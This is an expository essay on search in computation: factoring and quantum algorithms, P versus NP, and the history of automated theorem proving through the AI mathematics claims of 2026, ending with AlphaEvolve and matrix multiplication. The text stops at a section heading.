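Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. The obvious method is to try every possible divisor up to its square root. This takes time exponential in the number of digits, so most later progress has come from searching for something other than a divisor.

The number 1,649 is a good example. Dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by 1,649 leaves 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649, which means 1,649 divides 114² − 80², or (114 − 80) × (114 + 80) = 34 × 194. A fast method known since Euclid gives 17 as the common factor of 34 and 1,649. The other factor of 1,649 is 97.

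The useful remainders are products of small primes, because it is easy to see which of them multiply to a square. The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, collects many of these and then picks out a combination that multiplies to a square. The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea John Pollard had in 1988, works partly in a larger number system where the numbers to break down are smaller, so more of them are useful. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, says this sieve takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps to factor an n-digit number, compared with 2^n for trying every divisor. The figure for the sieve depends on plausible but unproved conjectures about numbers, and the best proven bound is about 2^√n.

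The standard cost formulas, ignoring constant factors, give these rough totals for a 617-digit number, the size that the common RSA-2048 encryption system uses:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Trying every divisor | 10^308 |
| Quadratic sieve | 10^44 |
| Number field sieve | 10^35 |

The sieves remove almost all of the original search, but 10^35 steps are still far too many. In 2020, a team factored a 250-digit number with the number field sieve, using about 2,700 years of processor time.

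RSA relies on this difficulty. Anyone can multiply two large primes and publish the product, which others can then use to encrypt messages. Only someone who knows the primes can easily read those messages. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so confidence in RSA's security rests on a long record of failed attempts to find a shortcut. Experts have overestimated the difficulty before. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a particular 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994 after eight months, using the quadratic sieve.

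A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that encryption is secure. Factoring is probably not NP-complete, according to Aaronson, so it could be easy even if the hardest problems in NP are not. Encryption also needs keys that are almost always hard to break, but P ≠ NP would guarantee only that some instances are hard.

### Shor's algorithm

In 1994, Peter Shor found a way to factor numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer. His algorithm finds the length of a repeating pattern. For example, dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. So 15 divides 2⁴ − 1, which is (2² − 1) × (2² + 1), or 3 × 5. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is usually far too long for an ordinary computer to find.

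A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a weighted combination of many values, so it can compute the remainders for all the exponents in one pass. Reading the qubits at that point would give only one remainder at random, which would be useless. Shor's algorithm first applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes most of the possible readings cancel out. Those left reveal how often the remainders repeat. This works only because the remainders repeat in a regular pattern.

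Qubits make frequent errors, so a practical machine needs many physical qubits to protect each one used in the calculation. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, cut this to under a million without assuming better hardware. Much of the saving came from a 2024 result by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher. They showed that approximate arithmetic with an n-bit number needs only about n/2 error-corrected qubits, where researchers had widely assumed it needs at least n. Their method took about 2 trillion basic operations instead of 3 billion, but Gidney then reduced the 2 trillion more than a hundredfold.

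Two estimates from 2026 are much lower because they assume different hardware. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, propose using single atoms as qubits, which lasers can hold and move so that distant ones can interact. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, assume superconducting circuits that strongly suppress one of the two main types of error.

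| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

No existing machine has nearly enough qubits. According to Cain and colleagues, the most advanced quantum processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits in March 2026. The lowest estimate also assumes that a qubit can go about 100 years without the suppressed type of error, far longer than anyone has measured. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits if these errors came about once an hour. Most of Pappalardo's group work for Alice & Bob, which develops this type of qubit, and several of Cain's group work for Oratomic, which has a similar commercial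 interest in qubits made from atoms.

Elliptic-curve encryption shows that one problem can be harder than another for an ordinary computer but easier for a quantum computer. The best known attack on an ordinary computer takes exponential time, so elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter than RSA keys. But Shor's algorithm breaks both systems on a quantum computer, and the shorter keys then become a weakness. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that their machine could break Bitcoin's version in about an hour with fewer than 30,000 qubits. Governments and companies have begun to replace both systems with encryption based on other problems, for which nobody knows a fast quantum method, though here too nobody has proved that none exists.

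### Grover's algorithm and the limit on blind search

In 1996, Lov Grover found a quantum method for searching any set of candidates that a computer can test. The number of tests it needs is proportional to the square root of the number of candidates, so the 10^20 settings of the twenty-dial lock would take about 8 billion. Every candidate starts with the same small weight, and each test shifts a little more weight to the right one. The probability of reading a candidate is the square of its weight, so about √N steps are enough for N candidates.

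This is a large saving, but it only halves the exponent, as perfect alpha-beta pruning does in chess. Opening a lock with forty dials would again take about 10^20 tests. If an encryption system has no known weakness, its designers can therefore cancel Grover's gain by doubling the length of the key.

No method can do better than Grover's algorithm if testing candidates is the only way to learn about the problem. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved this before Grover published his algorithm. When only one of N candidates is different, each test can change the quantum state only slightly, so any method needs on the order of √N tests.

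The proof does not rule out fast quantum algorithms for SAT, because a solver can read the formula in addition to testing answers, but nobody has found one. Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, reviewed proposals for solving NP-complete problems with physical systems, from soap bubbles to time travel, and did not believe any would work efficiently.

### Gödel's letter and the value of creative leaps

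In March 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann to ask how far a machine could improve on trial and error. The letter, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (Gödel, 1956), considers a machine that decides whether a given statement has a proof of n symbols. Gödel wrote that if the number of steps grew only in proportion to n or n², machines could do all of a mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. He reasoned that one could set n so high that a longer proof would be useless.

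Gödel thought that such a machine was entirely possible. It would reduce N trials to about log N or (log N)² steps. For the twenty-dial lock, that would mean 66 steps or about 4,400 instead of 10^20. He knew that some number problems allow savings on this scale, and wondered whether testing if a number is prime was one of them. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved in 2002 that it is. The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart (2010) writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that its main question can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem.

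Most specialists now expect that P does not equal NP, the opposite of what Gödel found plausible. Aaronson gave a philosophical argument for this in 2006. If P equalled NP, he wrote, there would be "no special value in 'creative leaps'", and anyone who could follow a proof step by step would be Gauss. He soon clarified in a reply to a reader that the argument covers only creative work that a computer can quickly check, such as proofs and compact theories that fit a set of observations. He admitted that Mozart was a harder case than Gauss.

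Even within those limits, the claim depends on an algorithm fast enough to use, and P = NP doesn't guarantee one. Aaronson himself notes that an algorithm taking n^10,000 steps would be much slower in practice than one taking 1.00000001^n. The exponential algorithm would remain faster until n reached about 30 trillion.

In 1973, Leonid Levin described an algorithm that would solve SAT formulas that have solutions in polynomial time if P = NP. It runs every possible program, giving more time to shorter ones, and checks whatever they produce. If a fast program exists, Levin's method will eventually run it for long enough. But if that program is 1,000 bits long, the method is slower by a factor of about 2^1,000, so people would still need insight to find the program some other way. Windows on Theory's *Reasons to care* (2013) considers algorithms this slow extremely unlikely, and argues that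 finding one would attract huge investment in improving it. In practice, polynomial-time algorithms have usually been usable, or became so after further work.

Creative leaps could lose much of their value even if P ≠ NP. In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world in which some instances of NP problems are hard, but finding them takes so long that nobody ever encounters one. A computer there could quickly solve nearly every NP problem that people or nature produced, and encryption like RSA would be impossible. Nobody has proved that we don't live in that world, although the survival of modern encryption is some evidence against it.

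Even if P ≠ NP, insight can make some kinds of problem easy. In Aaronson's view, every efficient algorithm known for a non-trivial problem in NP depends on the problem's special structure. One of his examples is matching, and the algorithm for it also solves domino puzzles.

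## Theorem proving: from the Logic Theorist to the results of 2026

In his letter, Gödel asked how far a machine could improve on trying every possible proof. Five months later, in August 1956, the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, produced its first proof of a theorem in logic on a computer at the RAND Corporation in California. Simon later studied how people solve the mutilated chessboard.

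The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) traces this often-quoted result to experiments with the program's second version. For a later theorem, the program found a shorter proof than the published one, and Russell "responded with delight" when Simon showed it to him.

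### The Logic Theorist and the British Museum algorithm

Newell, Shaw and Simon contrasted their program with what they called the British Museum algorithm. The algorithm starts from the axioms and applies every rule in every possible way until it produces the theorem to be proved. The name alludes to the joke that monkeys with typewriters would eventually reproduce all the books in the British Museum. The algorithm will find a proof if one exists, but the search may take longer than a human lifetime.

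The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. It first tried substitution, looking for an axiom or known theorem that would become the wanted one when other expressions replaced its variables. For example, *Principia* has the axiom "if q, then p or q" and defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q". Replacing "p" with "not-p" in the axiom gives "if q, then not-p or q", which by definition is "if q, then p implies q", a theorem in the second chapter.

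If substitution failed, the program looked for a smaller problem. To prove q, it could find a known theorem of the form "p implies q" and then try to prove p. To prove that p implies r, it could find a known theorem that p implies q and then try to prove that q implies r.

Moews and Shrager got two versions of the Logic Theorist running, one from 1956 that its inventors had only simulated by hand and a teaching version from 1963. The 1956 version stops creating subproblems after 50 attempts at substitution. Such a small search can succeed partly because the program is allowed to use every earlier theorem in *Principia Mathematica*, including those it failed to prove. Whitehead and Russell had already chosen the lemmas and put them in a helpful order, so Lighthill's point about borrowed human knowledge applies here too.

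The heuristics also ruled out some correct proofs. Newell, Shaw and Simon explained that their program could never prove "p or not-not-not-p", which the British Museum algorithm would eventually prove. The 1963 version prints a proof of it, but only because one of its rules is faulty. Because that version can produce invalid proofs, its users would need a separate program to check them.

In 1960, the logician Hao Wang reported that his program had proved all of the 200-plus theorems in the chapters of *Principia Mathematica* on elementary logic in a few minutes of computation. It used rules like those of Gentzen's cut-free proofs, so it never had to guess a lemma. This better representation outperformed the Logic Theorist's heuristics on the theorems used to test them. The method worked because the theorems were short and the logic was simple. In richer mathematics, proofs without lemmas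 can become impractically long.

### Why a proof is harder to find than a move

A chess player has about 35 moves to consider and can list them all, but a mathematician can introduce a new object, definition or lemma at any step, and there is no complete list of those. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes starts with any finite list of primes and introduces a new number, their product plus one. Dividing this number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so it must have a prime factor that is not on the list. The theorem doesn't mention this number, but the proof is easy once someone thinks of it.

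Games also provide better feedback than theorem proving. Every game of Go ends with a winner, and AlphaGo Zero learned from that result. A failed proof attempt usually doesn't show whether it was one step from success or never had a chance. Self-play also gives a game program an opponent of its own strength, whereas a theorem prover needs a supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

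Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, show how fast the provable statements multiply. Joining every pair of k true statements with "and" gives k² new statements, ignoring duplicates and small factors. Repeating this with the new statements gives k^4, then k^8, and k^(2^j) after j rounds. This growth is doubly exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. Starting with the five axioms that *Principia* uses for elementary logic, three rounds would give 390,625 statements and five rounds about 2 × 10^22, all of them true but almost none worth knowing.

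### Two explanations of long human proofs

If a prover has b options at each step and the proof is D steps long, the search takes a time T of roughly b^D. Barkeshli and colleagues consider the usual ways to reduce this, such as searching from both ends or looking first for waypoints. They conclude that all of them leave the time exponential. To allow for such methods, they write the time as

T ≈ b_eff^(α × m),

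where m is the length of the shortest proof and α is a constant of about one. The effective branching factor, b_eff, is the number of options per step that remain after the heuristics have done their work. In a good system, it is not much larger than one.

This formula implies a limit on the length of the proofs a given computer can find. If b_eff is 2 and α is 1, a trillion attempts are enough for a proof of about 40 steps, and a million times as many would extend that only to 60. Better judgement helps more, because lowering b_eff to 1.1 would make a trillion attempts enough for about 290 steps.

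People have nevertheless found proofs that run to hundreds of pages. Barkeshli and colleagues give two explanations and think both are surely true. One is that people have found only the proofs that were easy enough to find. The other is that there are clever ways to prove the kinds of statement that arise in practice.

Abstraction is the main clever way to reduce m, because later proofs can use a known theorem or concept in a single step. The savings multiply when definitions build on other definitions. On a small scale, decimal notation lets us write a million with seven digits instead of a million strokes. Barkeshli and colleagues cite another paper's finding about Mathlib, the main library of proofs in the computer language Lean. In October 2025, its longest proof had about 600 lines. Written out as a tree in Lean's most basic terms, it would have about 10^104.

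Each new abstraction also gives the prover another option at every later step, so b rises as m falls. Finding an abstraction itself takes a search, and Barkeshli and colleagues guess that the search time grows exponentially with the abstraction's size. Mathematicians can avoid this exponential growth by building up small abstractions in layers, because each layer is quick to find even when the layers together replace an astronomically long argument.

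The formula is crude because it treats proof length as the only source of difficulty. A long routine calculation is easy because each step has only one sensible continuation, while the hardness result of Atserias and Müller shows that even short proofs can be hard to find. More usefully, the formula implies that a prover can improve in two different ways, by choosing better among the available steps or by inventing abstractions that shorten the proof.

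### AlphaGeometry: guess a point, then deduce

School geometry has a mild version of the problem of new objects. You can prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles by drawing a line from the corner where those sides meet to the middle of the third side. The two halves have the same three side lengths, so their angles match. The theorem doesn't mention that line, so the solver has to add it, a step mathematicians call an auxiliary construction.

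AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, combines a deduction engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules to the figure until it can derive nothing more. If it has not derived the theorem, the language model adds a point to the figure and the engine runs again. Because the engine only follows rules, the search is limited to which points to add.

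Few human geometry proofs exist in a form a computer can use, so the researchers made their own. They generated random figures, let the engine derive everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the parts of the figure that its proof used. If a proof used a point that the theorem's statement did not need, that point became an example of a useful construction. This produced 100 million theorems, of which about nine million needed a construction.

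On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 when human-written rules chose the constructions and 25 when the language model chose them, close to the average for a gold medallist. AlphaGeometry normally kept 512 candidate sequences of constructions at each stage, but it still solved 21 problems when it kept only eight. The model's guesses were therefore good enough to replace most of the search, as the policy network's were in Go. In both cases, much of the computation had moved into producing the training data.

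### AlphaProof: practising on variants of the problem

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, works on algebra and number theory and writes its proofs in Lean, so a computer can check every step. A neural network suggests the next steps, and a tree search similar to AlphaZero's selects which ones to explore. Unlike a move in a board game, a step may split the theorem into several cases, and the program must prove all of them. It scores such a step by the hardest case.

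To get enough training problems, the researchers had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many versions, producing about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement, and the program can learn by proving or disproving it.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated a huge number of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and trained by trying to prove them. Learning from each proof helped it prove slightly harder variants, and sometimes eventually the original problem. Mathematicians do something similar when they try a problem with small numbers first.

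At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth, which left the two programs one point short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean for them, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each of its three, while the students had nine hours for all six. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

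A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's researchers told Scientific American that their result came from reinforcement learning and from letting the model think for hours instead of minutes. These models search by writing out attempts, noticing mistakes and starting again. In OpenAI's 2026 results, Lean served mainly to check arguments the model had already found.

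### From test questions to open problems

Tests of mathematical ability have not stayed difficult for long. When the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had by then corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

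The people who set those problems already knew the answers. Open problems are still much harder. Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68, of which AI systems solved two on a fixed budget.

Early claims that AI had solved open problems did not hold up well. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. The model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

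A fairer test, First Proof, followed in February 2026. It consisted of ten unpublished results from leading mathematicians' work. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least two had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, took the outcome as a sign that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Barkeshli and colleagues stress that AI systems solved most of the problems without help within a week. The problems were intermediate results, though, so experts had already decided which lemmas were worth proving.

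In April, Barkeshli and colleagues wrote that there was no generally accepted example of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in narrow areas where a program searches a predetermined space. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model provided such an example by disproving a conjecture of Erdős. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n.

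Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, said the result was undoubtedly a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes another mathematician's praise for the model's "ingenious ideas" and reports that Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture.

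On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results, from an early version of Astra. One concerns networks in which every two points are linked and every link has one of k colours. The largest such network without a triangle of a single colour has five points when k is 2 and 16 when k is 3. With three colours, the 16-point network's 120 links can already be coloured in about 10^57 ways, so a program cannot get far by trying them all. Astra's proof shows that the maximum number of points grows faster than exponentially with k.

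OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who took this to be the cost per problem, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Experts interviewed by Scientific American said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade.

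### The Navier–Stokes claim and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI said that an internal model had proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work began only a week earlier.

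According to The Next Web, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that formalizing and checking the proof took another 17 hours. OpenAI had not published the proof when it announced the result.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who were working on related problems, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing power to reach a solution. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that OpenAI denies this. Buckmaster and Alpöge published their own papers with Lean proofs that anyone can check.

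On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which form 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and that most of the published results came from one fixed procedure, which averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. The exceptions included a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

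International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture among OpenAI's claims. The conjecture concerns the limits of search. If it is true and P is not equal to NP, then for many optimization problems no fast method can guarantee a better approximation than the simple methods already known. Mathematicians had not confirmed this or the other major claims, and the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the results.

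Errors came to light within a day, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

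| OpenAI's 2026 results | Reported effort | Formal proofs at release |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | About $2,000 of tokens; failures not disclosed | All ten |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | OpenAI reports one, but did not publish the proof with its announcement |
| 372 families of results, October | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result; about 4,000 problems posed | About 42% of main results |

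A Lean proof rules out sign errors in the steps it covers, but not every kind of mistake. The company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) warns that someone still has to check which axioms the proof uses and whether the formal statement matches the original question. An error in one definition can make the formal version of a famous problem easy.

### New ideas or fast recombination

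Blind search cannot explain these results. A ten-page proof of 5,000 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, is one of 10^20,000 possible texts. A model that found it within a million attempts would have an effective branching factor of about 1.003 per word. This calculation overstates the achievement because the same proof can be worded in many ways, but no plausible correction would make blind search a sufficient explanation.

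The model may have had an insight even if, as critics say, its results recombine known techniques. The missing citations in August support the critics' description, but a recombination can be an insight in the sense used so far if it makes the remaining search small. The colouring argument for the chessboard also uses only counting and a familiar pattern, and much good human mathematics consists of noticing that a method from one field solves a problem in another.

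It would be more impressive if a model invented a new concept that later proofs could use. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, argues that people do this when they get stuck. On this account, a new abstraction is worth looking for when finding it and using it to solve the problem should take less effort than carrying on as before. John Napier, for example, invented logarithms because he found long multiplications tedious and prone to error.

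Aenugu considers it an open question whether language models can invent abstractions instead of combining those they learned from people. In one experiment, GPT-2 could not come up with the concept of zero by itself, but it learned the concept from a few examples. This is weak evidence about the models of 2026, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far smaller.

Aenugu also suggests that machines may invent fewer useful concepts because they lack human limits on memory and patience. This seems doubtful as a general rule. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that even an agent a billion times faster than a person could not handle a proof with 10^100 steps, so machines need abstractions too. They may need them later than people do, and choose ones that people find hard to follow.

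The unit-distance result is the best evidence of a reusable idea. OpenAI lists five later papers by other researchers that build on it, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. The October manuscripts have no such follow-up work yet, and some may never have any. A proof does little to shorten later searches if nobody can extract the idea from it. A mathematician quoted in *Information Age* said that if he had received one of the manuscripts as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin", because he could not understand it.

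The model's success rate is hard to judge because OpenAI chose the problems and published only the results it considered significant enough. If each of the 372 families answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model produced a publishable result for about one in eleven. Most mathematicians would consider that an excellent rate for open problems at three hours each. But someone with one particular problem to solve should not expect the same success. According to Fakti.bg, the release contains no solutions to the five remaining Millennium problems.

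Knowing where to look also helps a great deal. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in September, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten it". He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions. A rumour suggests that a problem is ready to be solved, even though it contains no proof, and choosing such problems has always been a large part of a mathematician's skill.

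AI's effect on everyday research is large but less dramatic. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. Only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

On the evidence so far, the models have greatly reduced the number of steps worth trying, and at least once they have found an idea that experts had missed and could then use. Nobody has yet shown that the models can build up layers of new concepts, as mathematicians have done for centuries. In Barkeshli and colleagues' model, building such layers is the main way to get past the limit on proof length.

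## Programs that search for new algorithms and constructions

Some open problems in mathematics require finding an object, such as a faster algorithm or a larger set of points with a certain property, rather than a proof. The object may be very hard to find, but a computer can check it in moments. Since 2022, Google DeepMind has built several systems that search for such objects, and their best-known test is matrix multiplication.

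### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices, A and B, gives a third, C. Under the schoolbook rule, each of C's four entries is the sum of two products. For example, the top right entry is c12 = a11 × b12 + a12 × b22, where a12 is the number in row 1 and column 2 of A. Computing all four entries takes eight multiplications.

Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven multiplications are enough to multiply two 2×2 matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) write out his seven products in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Two of them are p1 = a11 × (b12 − b22) and p2 = (a11 + a12) × b22. Their sum is c12, an entry of the product matrix, because the two a11 × b22 terms cancel. That entry still takes two multiplications, but Strassen reuses p1 for c22 and p2 for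 c11.

His method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it doesn't save time when the entries are single numbers. But it never reverses the order of A and B, so the entries can also be matrices, which are much slower to multiply than to add. A solver can split a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix into four blocks, and keep splitting each block into four for ten levels in all. The schoolbook rule needs 8^10 multiplications, about 1.07 billion, and Strassen's needs 7^10, about 282 million. For n-by-n matrices, the work grows as n^2.81 instead of n^3.

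### The search space of AlphaTensor

Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices A and B using 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. To improve on this, a solver must find a list of fewer than 49 terms that together produce the product matrix C. Each term multiplies a weighted sum of A's 16 entries by a weighted sum of B's 16 entries, then adds some multiple of the result to each of C's 16 entries. Three lists of 16 numbers therefore describe each term.

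AlphaTensor, which Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind described in October 2022, allowed only whole numbers from −2 to 2 as the coefficients in each term. That gives 5^48 possible terms, about 3.6 × 10^33, and about 10^1,644 sequences of 49 terms. AlphaTensor treated the search as a single-player game that starts from a 16-by-16-by-16 block of numbers defining the multiplication. Each move subtracts one term, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. As in AlphaZero, a neural network proposed moves and a tree search chose among them.

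AlphaTensor found a list of 47 terms, but the list works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With ordinary numbers, it can produce answers that are off by a multiple of two.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's next two systems searched for programs. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues published FunSearch in *Nature* in January 2024. It gives a language model some of the best programs so far, and the model writes a variation. An evaluator runs the new program and scores its output. The system keeps the good programs for later rounds.

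Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why searching for a program that generates an object can work better than altering the object directly. Many of the best mathematical objects can be described by short programs, unlike countless mediocre ones, so a search among short programs tends to avoid the mediocre ones. This is a change of representation, like the colouring of the chessboard, but it applies to many problems.

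FunSearch's main success was with cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions in each direction, where no three points lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, the grid has 3^8 = 6,561 points and therefore about 10^1,975 subsets. FunSearch evolved only a short function that gives each point a priority. A fixed routine then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. This produced a cap set of 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496.

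AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs only thousands of samples from stronger language models, while FunSearch used millions from a small one. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code, compared with 10 to 20 for FunSearch. It can also use around 100 hours of computing to test a single program, so fewer samples do not necessarily mean less computation.

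For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve tried to improve a program that searches for the list of terms, rather than writing the list itself. It started with a standard program that adjusts all the numbers in a list little by little to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points, rounded the results so it could check them exactly, and recorded the shortest correct list. In one case, 15 successive changes to the code led to a much better program. The changes included adding random noise and penalising numbers far from a whole or half number.

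One of the improved programs found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying it recursively to 1,024-by-1,024 matrices takes about 255 million multiplications, a tenth fewer than Strassen's method. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved the best known result in 14 and matched it in 38.

Novikov and colleagues describe the 48-multiplication method as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they do not work recursively. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, also mention an earlier announcement of a similar result that requires complex numbers. In 2025, they had converted AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only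 fractions.

Nobody has found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 47 multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists this as an open problem and warns that someone might solve it "merely with scaled-up compute, yielding no mathematical insight".

### The matrix multiplication exponent in 2026

Theorists are more interested in the exponent ω, the lowest power of n that describes how the work grows for very large matrices. The schoolbook rule gives 3. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the bound to about 2.3755 by 1990, and Josh Alman and colleagues held the record in 2025. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) and *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lowered it again.

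| Year | Work | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807355 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | Zadeh | 2.371159 |

The upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent fell by 0.43 in the first 21 years and by 0.004 in the next 36. All the recent improvements refine one technique, the laser method, which turns finding a bound into an optimization problem. Any valid setting of its parameters proves a bound, so the search does not have to find the best one.

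Dupont and colleagues restated the problem so that graphics processors could work on it in parallel, which let them use nearly 7 million parameters instead of about 25,000. Ordinary optimization methods then produced about 60 per cent of their improvement, and AlphaEvolve's changes to the optimization program produced the rest. Zadeh used symmetries to reduce the search to 212,820 numbers and got a slightly better result with established optimization tools.

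These gains have no practical value. Even for matrices with a billion rows, the difference between the two 2026 exponents changes the work by about 0.04 per cent. Dupont and colleagues think larger improvements probably need new mathematical ideas.

### Sixty-seven problems

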